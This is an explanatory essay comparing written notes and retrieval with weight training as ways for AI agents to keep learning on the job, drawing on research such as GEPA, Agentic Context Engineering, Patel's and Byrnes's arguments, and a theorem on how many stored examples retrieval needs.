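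Full logs help to recover such reasons. They record failed attempts as well as the one that worked, so they automatically include the number of tries, which Collins wanted experimenters to publish. An agent can also compare a successful run with a failed one, or repeat a run with one thing changed, far more easily than a physicist can hang another crystal. But a log contains only what passed through the harness. If a run succeeded because a colleague had restarted the server that morning, the restart will not appear in the log or in any note made from it.

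Unrecognised knowledge remains an obstacle, but a smaller one than in a laboratory, because code and logs sometimes record details that the agent did not notice.

Another obstacle is that reading does not change a frozen model. The Glasgow physicist who watched Checkhov at work could later repeat the measurement at Stanford, partly because he had become better at it. A frozen model does not get better at using a note by rereading it, even a thousand times. For a fact or a short procedure, the only drawback is that the note takes up space in the context window. The limitation matters more when the skill is telling apart cases that are hard to describe, such as a ring with enough grease and one with slightly too little. Somatic knowledge is the nearest human counterpart. A software agent has no muscles to train, but it may still have to make fine distinctions by eye or react faster than it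 can read. It can store labelled pictures, which convey more than words, or a program that does the measuring. If neither works, the model would have to improve through practice, which a frozen model cannot do.

Collective knowledge is the hardest kind to judge. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) argue that models lack it because expert groups form their judgements mainly in conversation. Their main example is a survey in which Collins sent gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor attacking the standard design of their detectors. One respondent remarked, "This man knows how to write a scientific paper." The physicists still chose not to pursue it, because they had never heard of the journal or the author, noticed that the journal's papers mostly cited each other, and recognised the style of a crank. Collins and Thorne grant that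 a model might arrive at similar criteria from written sources, but they doubt that physicists would trust a statistical substitute for their own sense of what is relevant.

This argument gives no reason to prefer training to notes, because developers cannot train on unrecorded conversations either. An agent working in a company may have an advantage over a model trained on public text, because it can read messages and meeting transcripts. Collins and Thorne count emails and texts between people who already know each other as a continuation of speech, and they think a model could one day learn by sitting in on an expert community. Even then, they expect it would lack something, as Collins did. After 45 years among these physicists, he could follow their subject but had never served an apprenticeship in physics as a whole.

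Group standards also change. A note can record that the finance department accepted a late invoice in May because the supplier was new. But the department may not have discussed whether it would do so again in October, so the agent will sometimes have to ask.

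## The view that written memory is enough for most work

Much of what an agent has to learn in a job is information that someone could tell it, such as which status code means cancelled. Some developers conclude that agents can do most of their learning by keeping notes, and that companies can leave the weights unchanged between releases. Letta, which sells memory software for agents and so has a commercial interest in the answer, gives the fullest statement of this view. According to its *Continual Learning in Token Space* (2025), "updates to learned context, not weights, should be the primary mechanism" by which agents learn from experience.

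### The case for notes

The argument starts from how much a model's behavior already depends on its context window. Letta points out that two copies of one model, given different instructions and documents, can behave like different agents with different knowledge. On this view, a strong model that does a job badly usually lacks information rather than ability, so adding the missing information to its context is enough.

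In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a new engineer may need six months to learn a company's code, while a model reads the code into its context window and starts work. Amodei thinks that large-scale training plus in-context learning "may just be enough" for what he calls a country of geniuses in a data center. Patel objected that programming is unusual because the code itself serves as a written memory, which few other jobs have. His video editors spend months learning his taste and his audience's. When he asks models to pick clips from a transcript, they do a seven-out-of-ten job, and he can't coach them as he would an employee. Amodei expects a future model to learn the job from past edits, viewers' comments and questions to the staff. Whether it can depends on how much of Patel's taste those sources reveal.

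Notes also work after one example. Training the rule about cancelled orders into the weights took several hundred question-and-query pairs, while the note took one correction from a manager. Letta attributes part of the difference to the feedback, because a written comment can identify a mistake in a way that a score alone cannot. Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues saw the effect in *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026), using an artificial task of finding a path between two labelled points in a network. With reinforcement learning alone, scores stayed near zero for about 250 training steps. When a language model could also rewrite the prompt after reading where a proposed path had failed, scores began to rise at around step 50.

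Supporters add that notes leave a model's other abilities intact, whereas training can erase old abilities, which is known as catastrophic forgetting, and make later learning harder. When Tiwari and colleagues trained a model on mathematics by reinforcement learning and then on a fact-checking task, its fact-checking accuracy fell to about zero and stayed there. A bad note is also easier to undo than bad training, because the agent's owner can restore an earlier version of the file.

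*Externalizing Plasticity* takes this reasoning furthest. It proposes a frozen model with a symbolic "notebook" that records group decisions as graphs of objects, events and qualities. Its rule is that "New skills enter via the notebook, never the model weights". On CLEAR, a benchmark of learning from changing real-world data, the system's mean accuracy was 8.4 points higher than that of plain fine-tuning. Its score for backward transfer, the change in accuracy on earlier tasks after learning later ones, was −2.1, against −18.4 for fine-tuning. But plain fine-tuning includes no protection against forgetting, so it is easy to beat. The paper also predicts that the model will rely less on the notebook over time, and it is hard to see how a frozen model could do so.

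A note that helps an agent with one family of tasks may hurt it on another. *RIZZ* (2026), a system for agents whose weights the developer cannot change, therefore keeps separate notes for each family.

Notes can also carry over to the next model. *Skill Training with Corruption and Reconstruction Loop* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) observes that fine-tuning ties what a model learns to one version of it, and that many of the strongest models are closed to outside training. A company that upgrades its model every few months would have to repeat the fine-tuning each time, but could keep its notes.

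Letta also expects better models to make better use of the same notes. In *Memory Models* (2026), Letta calls models a depreciating asset and written memory "an appreciating asset". A higher score after an upgrade would not be enough to confirm this forecast, since the new model might do better even without notes. A proper test would repeat Lorica's comparison with a blank memory on both the old and new models, to measure which gains more from the notes.

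If these claims hold, new releases make models more intelligent, so notes don't have to do that and only need to last until the next release. Suppose an agent can spare 400,000 tokens for notes that load every time, and it adds 4,000 tokens a day. The space will run out after 100 days, and by then a newer model may be available to condense the notes.

### GEPA: rewriting prompts after failures

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) compared written instructions directly with weight updates in *GEPA*. GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, improves the prompts of a system built on a frozen model. The paper counts how many rollouts each method uses, where a rollout is one attempt at a task and its scoring.

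1. Divide the tasks. A feedback set supplies the lessons, and a selection set serves only to compare versions of the prompt.
2. Choose a version. The program picks one of the prompts in its pool, which at first holds only the original.
3. Attempt. The system tries a few feedback tasks. The program keeps the reasoning, the tool calls, the scores and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error messages.
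4. Reflect. A language model reads this record beside the current prompt, judges which instructions led to success or failure, and writes a new version.
5. Check. The system repeats the same few tasks. If the new version scores higher, the program tries it on the whole selection set and adds it to the pool. If not, the program drops it.
6. Repeat until the rollouts run out, then keep the version with the best average on the selection set.

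The search tends to get stuck if it always chooses the prompt with the best average. GEPA instead chooses among prompts that lead on at least one selection task, and favours those that lead on more. If prompt A leads on six tasks and prompt B on two, it picks A three times in four. It still picks B sometimes, since B may contain a lesson that A lacks. On four tasks, this rule gave an average gain of 12.4 points, about twice as much as always picking the prompt with the best average.

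One system in the experiments answers questions by searching twice. The original prompt for the second search was a single line requesting a query. GEPA replaced it with instructions to look for what the first search missed. For example, if the first document gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the whole region, the model should search for the region.

The comparison used Qwen3-8B, an open model with about eight billion weights. GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, trained a LoRA adapter with 24,000 rollouts per task. Full fine-tuning gave a similar result.

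| Task | Original model | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer (checking claims against several documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (using an outside model without leaking private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
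| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA did better than GRPO on five of the six tasks with about a sixth of the rollouts. Most of its lead comes from the two tasks that involve searching several documents, where a prompt can include good instructions for searching. GRPO did clearly better on competition mathematics, where there is less to explain in a prompt. GRPO may also have had too few rollouts to reach its best performance. Agrawal and colleagues note that other projects use up to hundreds of thousands, and on IFBench their trained model ended up slightly worse than the original. The experiment therefore shows that prompts can improve faster than weights when rollouts are limited, but it doesn't show that optimizing prompts gives better final results.

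GEPA's results also support the claim that notes can move between models. Prompts that GEPA developed on Qwen3-8B raised the average score of GPT-4.1 Mini, a stronger model from another company, from 53.0 to 62.0. Prompts developed on GPT-4.1 Mini itself raised it to 65.2, so about three-quarters of the gain carried over.

*Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026), of which Agrawal was also a joint first author, is less favourable. It concludes that text alone typically cannot match the gains from training. On a harder version of HoVer, the original weights with an improved prompt scored 10.6 per cent, trained weights with the original prompt scored 11.6, and the two together scored 21.2. On mathematics, new weights accounted for nearly all of the improvement, from 20.0 to 47.2 per cent. Tiwari and colleagues link this to their mathematics model's weakness at following instructions, which would make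 any prompt less useful. The prompts and weights were also developed together, so each method might have produced better results alone.

GEPA doesn't always find a better instruction. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) used it to try to make Qwen3-8B endorse a user's actions when a person would, instead of approving too readily, but after about 8,000 scored responses it had not improved on the original instruction. Knowing what other people would approve of is close to what Collins calls collective knowledge, though one failed search can't show that no instruction would work.

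In *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026), GEPA made the same model much better at tic-tac-toe but also more repetitive. Against one opponent, 200 games followed 96 different sequences of moves with the old prompt and six with the new one. The model still fell well short of a simple reference player, and the paper concludes that closing the gap would take weight updates. But these disappointing results all come from versions of one small model, and Letta's claim is about strong models.

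### Agentic Context Engineering: editing a playbook in small steps

GEPA rewrites a whole prompt at a time and tends to keep it short. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents need long, detailed notes, and that rewriting them risks losing the detail. In one run, a model that rewrote its notes after every task had built up 18,282 tokens of notes and reached 66.7 per cent accuracy. At the next step it cut them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1 per cent, below the 63.7 per cent it had achieved with no notes. Zhang and colleagues call this context collapse.

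The ACE method stores lessons as separate entries in a playbook, each with an identifier and counts of how often it has helped or harmed. One model plays three roles. The Generator attempts a task and marks which entries were useful or misleading, the Reflector draws lessons from the attempt, and the Curator turns those lessons into a few new or corrected entries. Ordinary code, rather than a language model, then merges these into the playbook, so no single step can erase the rest of the playbook. A further step removes entries that are close in meaning to others.

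Zhang and colleagues tested ACE with DeepSeek-V3.1, a large open model, on AppWorld and two finance tasks. In AppWorld, an agent writes code to operate simulated everyday applications such as email. The finance tasks involve labelling figures in company reports and calculating with them. The table gives average scores after each method had learned from training tasks.

| Method | AppWorld | Finance |
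|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 42.4 | 69.1 |
| Worked examples in the context window | 46.0 | 69.6 |
| GEPA | 46.4 | 72.5 |
| ACE, with correct answers to learn from | 59.4 | 81.9 |
| ACE, without correct answers | 57.2 | 77.1 |

On AppWorld, ACE also needed only 357 rollouts, compared with 1,434 for GEPA. It could learn there without being given correct answers because code that fails produces an error the Reflector can use. Labelling financial figures provides no such feedback, and when ACE had to learn that task as it went along without answers, accuracy fell from 70.7 to 67.3 per cent. An agent doing office work may often lack feedback too, because nobody tells it whether last week's report was right.

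None of the rival methods in these tests trained the weights, so the results are good evidence about how to write notes but only indirect evidence that notes can replace training.

Later work has improved on ACE and identified some of its weaknesses. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) has an agent revise both the notes and the method for taking them. This approach reached higher training accuracy than ACE with 4.8 times fewer rollouts, and its notes ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens depending on the task. *Counterfactual Distillation* (2026) reports that the released version of ACE only adds entries and does not prune them effectively, so it capped the playbook at 100 entries in its own experiments.

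*Continual Learning Bench* tests whether agents improve with experience in six fields, including database queries and forecasting disease outbreaks. Tasks in each field share a hidden structure that an agent can discover only if it remembers earlier tasks. According to *An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement*, an online guide to the research, the systems tested included ACE, and plain in-context learning beat the dedicated memory products. This is evidence against elaborate memory software, including the kind Letta sells, but not evidence for training, because plain in-context learning also leaves the weights unchanged.

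### Learning a craft from finished work

Screenwriting has no error messages or correct answers, and screenwriters may struggle to explain what they do. Li and colleagues had a frozen model learn screenwriting from 20 professionally written short-drama serials. They reduced each episode to an outline, had an agent write the episode from the outline, and had a second agent compare the result with the original. A third agent turned the differences into rules of at most 1,200 tokens each. Without that limit, one rule had grown to 2,500 lines and read like a record of particular stories.

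On six serials the agent had not seen, 67 per cent of its episodes stopped in the middle of the action, compared with 62 per cent of professional episodes. Without the 23 rules, the figure was 34 per cent. With 131 rules taken from the finished scripts alone, it was 32 per cent. Li and colleagues explain that professional scripts don't contain the model's mistakes, so studying them cannot reveal what it needs to correct. The percentages measure a habit of the genre, not the quality of the scripts, and the experiment included no trained model for comparison. Still, it suggests that an agent can write down some of a craft that its practitioners never put into words.

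### What supporters concede, and what would prove them wrong

Letta accepts that context windows are limited and expects agents eventually to move some notes into the weights for efficiency. *Memory Models* also acknowledges that today's models are poor at writing notes for their own future use. Their notes become vague after repeated rewriting, are too specific to reuse, or fail to change what the agent does. Letta reports in *Evaluating Memory in Production Agents* (2026) that the memories of many of its own long-running agents have become messy.

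Letta's remedy is to train specialised models to write notes, rewarding the models when later tasks go well. Better notes would then depend on weight updates in the model that writes them, so the position doesn't rely on written memory alone. The agent would still store what it learns on a particular job as text.

Zhang and colleagues concede that if no model can extract useful lessons from a field, the playbook won't contain any. Amodei describes in-context learning as a little weaker and shorter-term than how people learn on the job, and says Anthropic is also working on models that keep learning after release.

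Supporters of the view can explain any single failure by saying that a better note would have worked, but if they can always say this, no result could count against the view. A fair test would give a strong frozen model notes that cover the job, make sure they are in the context window, and compare the model with a copy trained on the same experience. The view would be wrong if the trained copy did clearly better on held-out tasks in many common kinds of work and newer models did not narrow the gap. GEPA did worse than training on competition mathematics, which is a result of this sort, but only for one small model and one kind of task. The test also needs a definition of "most work", because notes might be enough for nine tasks in ten and still fall short on the tenth, which could be the one that companies pay experts to do.

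## The view that expertise has to be in the weights

Some writers on AI think notes can store what an expert knows but cannot make a frozen model an expert. Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, illustrates this with saxophone lessons. A child normally learns by blowing into the instrument, listening and adjusting. Patel imagines a teacher who instead sends each pupil away at the first mistake, writes down what went wrong, and gives the instructions to the next pupil, who tries to play Charlie Parker from them. The teacher improves the instructions after each failure. Patel thinks no child would learn this way, however good the instructions became, and that this is the only way users can teach a language model.

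Playing the saxophone, like riding Polanyi's bicycle, depends on the body, and no text can train a player's lips. The analogy is therefore imperfect for agents that work mostly with text. A new session of a model is also more like a trained saxophonist joining an unfamiliar band than like a new pupil. Such a player may need only a page about how the band plays.

Patel's other examples, in the same Dwarkesh Podcast essay of June 2025, are closer to what agents do. When he writes with a model, its first suggestions are bad, so he rewrites the paragraphs and shows it the results. After about four paragraphs it starts to make good suggestions, but when the session ends, it loses what it learned about his style. He doubts that a written summary could preserve this. He reports that even Claude Code often undid an improvement he and it had worked out together, because the session summary left out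 the reason for it.

But in the first example the model picked up his style from paragraphs in its context window while its weights were frozen, and he could save those paragraphs in a file. In the second, one more sentence in the summary might have been enough. Both examples are better evidence against short summaries than against written memory. They are less informative about what a human editor picks up over several years, which may not fit into any file a model could use.

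Patel isn't satisfied with training either. His editors improved by noticing small things, and he doesn't think they would have if he had needed to build a reinforcement-learning exercise for each part of their job. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he describes a dinner where a biologist said her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel answers that every laboratory prepares its slides differently, and it isn't worth building a training program for each small task in each laboratory. He concludes that AI needs to learn on the job, as people do.

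Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who replied to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, thinks the gap between how people and models learn is one of degree. He argues that people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, and that reinforcement learning could work in much the same way. Models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but they are improving at both. He expects that simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would solve Patel's podcasting tasks, and thinks better learning on the job may well come from building on in-context learning.

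Patel's forecast has changed little, but he now expects more gradual progress. In June 2025 he gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person, and he expected the value of models to jump once researchers solved the problem. By December he expected companies to release early versions of this ability in 2026 and to need another five to ten years to reach human level.

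### Byrnes and the missing linear algebra

In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that better written memory might not help, because the harder part of continual learning is building new knowledge. He says discussions of the problem too often focus on losing information instead. His model of real learning is AlphaZero, which began with random play and became an expert at board games by playing against itself and changing its weights. He compares a scratchpad to notes for a 15-year-old, which could not replace the 20 years it takes to become a world expert.

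Byrnes proposes a thought experiment in which developers remove all linear algebra (the mathematics of matrices) and everything that depends on it from a language model's training data. After training, they put several linear algebra textbooks into the model's context window and ask it difficult questions that the books don't answer directly. Byrnes strongly predicts that the model would fail.

His reasoning depends on how a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, processes text. To produce each token, it passes the text once through a fixed stack of layers, which is called a forward pass. Each layer can use only what the layers below it have computed. Some concepts have to be learned in order, since a reader needs to know what a matrix is to understand matrix multiplication, and needs to understand matrix multiplication to understand eigenvectors. Suppose, for illustration,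 that a model has 60 layers and needs six of them for each new concept. It can then work through a chain of at most ten new concepts in one pass. A model trained on linear algebra already has the early concepts in its weights and can use all its layers on the question.

One commenter replied that the model doesn't have to do everything in one pass. It can write down what it has worked out, such as an explanation of matrices in simpler terms, and read it on the next pass. The software also stores the intermediate results for earlier tokens, which the model can use in later passes. The commenter argued that these stored results serve essentially the same purpose as updated weights.

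Byrnes answered that the model's own notes are just more textbook material. The model reads them "with fresh eyes" each time, so if it could not understand the original books within one pass, it won't understand its notes either. A student can use her notes because her brain changed while she wrote them. If she could send them back in time to herself before the course, he says, they would not help her much.

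This answer assumes that no text could help such a model understand linear algebra quickly enough. The commenter thought that reinforcement learning might teach a model to write explanations that suit its own early layers. Nobody had run this experiment when Byrnes wrote, and it would be a good test of the disagreement. It would have to distinguish a model that cannot use the new concepts from one that uses them slowly. A model can often replace a difficult term with its definition, then replace the terms in that definition, writing out each step. This may be too slow for inventing a new field but fast enough for answering an exam question.

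Byrnes's title refers to a related claim. Suppose a transformer learns to imitate a game-playing program that improves over a million rounds of training. If developers then freeze the transformer's weights, Byrnes expects it to copy the level of play it has seen but not to keep improving as the program would. To keep improving, it would have to simulate millions of weight changes without changing its own. Another commenter noted that a transformer's number of layers limits how many learning steps it can imitate in one pass, however long its context window.

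A third commenter offered a small counterexample. He had trained an older type of network on runs of 50 rounds to imitate a standard method of choosing among several gambling machines. With its weights fixed, the network kept learning successfully until round 100. But the method only has to track how often each machine has paid out, which is much simpler than learning a profession.

Byrnes also grants that frozen models can do a great deal. He thinks that a person who had read two billion lines of code could do an eight-hour programming task by combining familiar ideas, without learning anything new. He objects to Amodei's "country of geniuses". Such a country, sealed off for a century, would invent new sciences, and Byrnes does not believe that frozen models with long context windows could. Someone could accept his argument and still think that notes are enough for most office work, since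 a fact such as the meaning of status 9 requires no new concepts.

### The diary and the frozen novice

Xu, Dai and Zhang extend the argument to ordinary agents by comparing an agent's memory to a diary. A lesson written in a diary helps the writer only if they open the diary and the new situation is similar enough to remind them of the lesson, whereas a lesson they have absorbed is available everywhere. A harness can make sure an agent's notes are opened by loading them at the start of every session. Getting the agent to recognize when a note applies is harder because, like Ryle's weak chess player, it may not see which one fits the situation.

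Xu and colleagues also draw on a 1981 study by Michelene Chi and her colleagues, which found that novices sort physics problems by visible features, such as an inclined plane, while experts sort them by the principle that solves them, such as the conservation of energy. Xu and colleagues take this to mean that expertise comes from reorganising knowledge rather than from storing more examples. They argue that this happens in the brain as memories of particular events gradually change the connections that hold general knowledge. An agent that only writes notes begins every session with the same weights, which they call the frozen novice problem. In programmers' terms, the agent is "permanently doing .predict(C), never .train()", where C is the content of its context window.

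The description "frozen novice" fits some agents better than others. A current language model was trained on a great deal of physics and can sort physics problems as an expert would from the start, so it is not a novice in physics even though its weights are frozen. It may be a novice in a company's unwritten conventions, but someone who understands those conventions can write down the principles behind them as well as individual cases. Xu and colleagues accept that a frozen model can apply an abstract rule from its context window, and that an agent can improve a great deal by collecting such rules. They insist only that the improvement disappears when the rule is not in the context window.

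### How many examples each route needs

Their theorem is about combinations the agent has not seen before. Suppose a hospital's agent must learn how k drugs interact, and has to give the right answer for any two of them. The number of pairs is

N = k(k−1)/2

The agent has stored the correct answers for n different pairs. When it meets one of these, it looks up the answer and is right every time. For any other pair, it retrieves some related examples, and the frozen model tries to work out the answer from them. Let ᾱ (alpha-bar) be the highest accuracy the model can reach on these unstored pairs. Its accuracy over all pairs is then at most

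n/N + (1 − n/N)ᾱ

If the hospital accepts a share δ of wrong answers, the agent's accuracy must be at least 1 − δ. Solving for n gives the least number of examples that retrieval needs, n_R:

n_R ≥ ((1 − δ − ᾱ)/(1 − ᾱ)) · k(k−1)/2

With 100 drugs there are 4,950 pairs. If the model gets 60 per cent of unstored pairs right and the hospital accepts 10 per cent errors, the agent must store 0.3/0.4, or three-quarters, of the pairs, which is about 3,713. The result depends heavily on ᾱ, as the following figures for δ = 0.1 show.

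| Concepts (k) | Pairs | Accuracy on unstored pairs (ᾱ) | Stored examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,950 | 0.60 | 3,713 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 0.80 | 2,475 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 0.89 | 450 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 0.90 | The bound vanishes |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 0.60 | 374,625 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 0.90 | The bound vanishes |

At ᾱ = 0.9, the model can meet the target on pairs it has never seen, so the theorem no longer requires a minimum number of stored examples. At ᾱ = 0.6, ten times as many drugs require about a hundred times as many stored examples. The formula also gives the number of distinct pairs, but pairs recur in practice. If they come up at random, an agent would have to see about 6,900 cases to collect 3,713 distinct pairs.

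A trained model can do better if a single rule gives the answer for every pair. Learning theory says that a suitable learner needs at most

n_P = O((d·log(1/δ) + log(1/β))/δ)

examples, where β is the accepted risk that an unlucky set of examples leaves it short of the target. The letter d stands for the complexity of the set of rules that the learner is choosing from. For yes-or-no answers, it is the largest number of cases for which the set contains a rule to match every possible pattern of answers. A set with few possible patterns has a low d, so a few examples are enough to find the right rule. The number of drugs does not appear in the bound, although d may grow with it.

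The O means "at most some constant times this". Xu and colleagues do not give the constant, and it matters for a domain of ordinary size. If d equals the number of drugs and β is 0.05, the expression, with natural logarithms, comes to about 2,333 for 100 drugs and 23,056 for 1,000. If the constant is 1, training is guaranteed to need fewer examples than the minimum for retrieval in both cases. If the constant is 5, training on 100 drugs is guaranteed to work only after 11,663 examples, which is more than twice the number of pairs. For 1,000 drugs the figure is about 115,000, still well below retrieval's minimum of 374,625. The theorem shows that training gains a large advantage once a domain is big enough, but not that it has one for an agent with 100 things to learn. The guarantee is also only an upper limit, so training may need far fewer examples.

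### The assumption that carries the theorem

The result depends on the assumption, which Xu and colleagues acknowledge, that the frozen model stays below the target on new pairs even after it has seen examples. They expect this to hold where the model saw little or nothing of the rule in training, as with a clinical protocol published after training, a company's own legal conventions or a specialised engineering standard. Longer context windows, better retrieval or a well-written rule could each raise ᾱ enough to remove the gap.

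The argument proves that ᾱ is low in one case, where the answers to different pairs are unrelated. Knowing how two drugs interact then reveals nothing about other pairs, so the model can only guess. A trained model can only guess too, because there is no rule to learn, and d is as large as the number of pairs. An earlier version of the argument used information theory to claim that a gap must remain when there is a rule, but the current version withdraws that claim. Without further conditions, including that the possible rules give different answers for a large share of pairs, researchers have to measure ᾱ.

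The comparison also somewhat favors the trained model. It assumes that the learner already knows which set of rules contains the right one, while the retrieval bound assumes that the frozen model reasons badly from examples. The paper's example shows how much this matters. Each concept is a number, and the answer for a pair comes from multiplying the two numbers, adding a secret constant c, and taking the remainder after division by a prime number p. If p is 97 and c is 5, then for 12 and 20 the product is 240, which leaves a remainder of 46, so the answer is 51. A learner who knows the form of the rule but not the constant can work out from this one example that c is 51 − 46 = 5, and then answer every other pair.

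Xu and colleagues say that the number of stored examples a frozen model would need grows with k², because language models are poor at this kind of arithmetic when p is large. But an agent that can run code doesn't need to do the arithmetic itself. If it too knows the form of the rule, it can work out the constant from one example, save a one-line script, and get every pair right without changing its weights. The illustration shows that storing answers is a bad way to remember a rule, but it isn't a good argument against storing the rule itself.

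Drug interactions probably fall in between. An agent could write down the few principles that explain many of them. Others are exceptions that an agent would have to store one by one, or a trained model would have to memorise. The case for training is strongest for patterns that a network can learn from examples but that neither people nor models can state, as with the ring of grease.

### What a prompt can change

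Theory might be able to establish how high ᾱ can go, but its main results seem to conflict. Some show limits on what any prompt can do, while others prove that a prompt can make a fixed transformer compute anything.

The limits come from attention, the part of each layer that lets a token draw on the tokens before it. The layer gives each of these tokens a score and turns the scores into shares that add up to one. If the scores are s₁, s₂ and so on, the share of token i is

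eˢⁱ / (eˢ¹ + eˢ² + …)

Suppose that "revenue" and "March" in a user's request have shares of 0.6 and 0.4. A note placed before the request adds new terms to the sum in the denominator and might take half of the total, which would leave the two words with shares of 0.3 and 0.2. The note adds information and makes the request count for less, but "revenue" still counts for one and a half times as much as "March". Training can change that ratio by changing how the layer computes the scores.

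Petrov, Torr and Bibi generalise this point in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (2023). Prefix-tuning places trained numbers, instead of words, before the input at every layer. It can do everything a written note can do and more, so its limits also apply to notes. They show that within a layer, a prefix cannot change how much attention the parts of the input receive relative to each other. It can only push the layer's output in a fixed direction. They conclude that prompts can bring out skills a model already has, but may not be able to teach it a task that needs new patterns of attention. A note can still have large indirect effects, because it changes the input to later layers and therefore the attention scores they compute.

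On the other side, Qiu and colleagues prove in *Ask, and It Shall Be Given* (2024) that one fixed transformer can compute any computable function if it receives the right prompt. The prompt acts as a program, which the transformer carries out step by step, writing down intermediate results as it goes. Petrov, Torr and Bibi also reach a positive result in a 2024 paper, showing that even a single attention unit with the right weights can approximate any continuous function if it is given a suitable prefix.

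These results are compatible because they concern different questions. The limits apply to one layer of a given model during one pass. The universal results let the mathematician choose the weights, and the proof about computable functions also allows as many steps as the program needs. They show that a suitable prompt exists, but an agent would still have to find it, fit it into the context window and follow it without mistakes. Byrnes accepts that a language model could imitate a universal computer in this way, but replies that it could do so without understanding what it was computing, and that no one could realistically use it to build a new science.

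A third line of research treats the context as a temporary change to the weights, which follows from simple algebra. Suppose part of a layer multiplies its input a by a matrix of weights W, and a note changes the input to a + Δ. Then

W(a + Δ) = (W + WΔaᵀ/(aᵀa))a

where aᵀ is a written as a row instead of a column. The left side has the original weights and an input changed by the note. The right side has the original input and changed weights. With single numbers, let W be 2 and a be 3, and let the note add 1. The left side is 2 × 4 = 8, and the right side is (2 + 2/3) × 3 = 8. Dherin and colleagues use this kind of equivalence in *Learning without training* (2025) to describe how a model learns from its context window. Xu and colleagues cite two further papers in which simplified transformers process examples in a way that amounts to training on them by gradient descent, the step-by-step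 method described earlier.

The change in the equation has rank one, like a rank-one LoRA adapter, and it depends on a, so it differs from one input to the next. An ordinary weight update can have a higher rank and applies the same change to every input, so the equation doesn't show that a note can replace every weight update.

None of this gives a value of ᾱ for a real model and a real job. That value depends on what the model learned in training and how well it reads the note.

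### Measuring the gap

Xu and colleagues propose an experiment to measure it. An agent works in one domain for many sessions but encounters each concept only in isolation. It then faces tasks that combine two or more concepts in ways it has never seen. The experimenters would compare four agents built on the same model: one retrieves past cases, one retrieves written rules drawn from those cases, one trains on its experience, and one uses both notes and training. All four would have the same number of examples and the same amount of compute, including the compute used to read long notes every time.

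The agent with written rules matters most to this dispute. The theorem's figure of 3,713 examples describes an agent that mostly looks up old answers, and it has little bearing on one that writes down a good rule after 50 cases. Xu and colleagues have not run the experiment on a leading model, and they describe existing comparisons between notes and training as mixed. They accept that if an agent with frozen weights consistently matched the trained one on new combinations, their claim about performance would be false in that domain and retrieval might be enough there.

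## The view that notes come first and training follows

Some researchers think an agent should write a lesson down at once, and that its developers should train the lesson into the weights later if it proves useful often enough. Under this plan, when the manager corrects the sales agent, it immediately notes that status 9 means cancelled. After a year it has similar notes on 40 tables, and its developers train the model to look for rows it should exclude before it counts anything. The codes stay in the notes because someone may change them next month.

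Tiwari and colleagues' results give this view some support. On their harder version of HoVer, an improved prompt and trained weights together scored about twice as high as either alone.

### Two memory systems in the brain

The plan resembles complementary learning systems, a theory of human memory that the psychologist James McClelland and colleagues set out in 1995. In this theory, the hippocampus, a brain structure, quickly records single episodes and keeps similar ones apart, so people can remember where they parked today without confusing it with where they parked yesterday. The neocortex, the brain's outer layer, slowly learns what many episodes have in common, such as how car parks are usually laid out. The hippocampus replays its episodes, often during sleep, and over weeks to years the neocortex learns the patterns they share.

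One network would have trouble doing both jobs. Suppose it has learned about many birds and then trains only on penguins. The updates that teach it that penguins can't fly also change weights it uses for robins, so it may start to get robins wrong. If the penguin examples are occasionally mixed in with examples of other birds, the network can settle on weights that work for all of them. But something has to store the penguin examples in the meantime, and in the brain the hippocampus does this.

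In an agent, the notes and logs would correspond to the hippocampus and the weights to the neocortex. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) adopts this comparison but points out that a person's old memory becomes open to change again when it is recalled, whereas a network's weights stay the same until the next round of training. The paper therefore proposes that when an agent's trained knowledge turns out to be wrong, the agent should put that knowledge back into text, correct it there, and only then train again.

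The comparison also fails in a way that matters more for tacit knowledge. The hippocampus records an episode, but a note contains only what the agent noticed and could put into words. Later training on the notes can't supply what is missing from them, though training on full logs or fresh attempts might.

### The modular memory proposal

Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026) give a detailed version of this view for AI in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. They divide an agent into a core model, a working memory for the current task, and a long-term memory that lasts between tasks. The long-term memory can hold text and numerical records that only a particular model can use.

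While the agent is at work, it learns only by writing to long-term memory and reading from it. Occasionally, after enough experience has built up, the system trains the core model on its stored memories. It also compresses and prunes those memories, as some agents with frozen models already do. Dorovatas and colleagues want the training to produce general skills, not a memorised copy of the notes. They expect less forgetting than with constant training, partly because the model would receive far fewer updates.

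They reject notes alone because long contexts take a lot of compute to process and make models less reliable, and because a frozen model can't adapt to fundamental changes in its work. They also reject constant training because it takes a lot of compute, needs careful adjustment each time and tends to erase old abilities. They believe combining the two would use fewer resources in the long run than either method alone, but they report no experiment that tests this. They don't specify exactly when to train, but suggest using idle periods, as the brain uses sleep.

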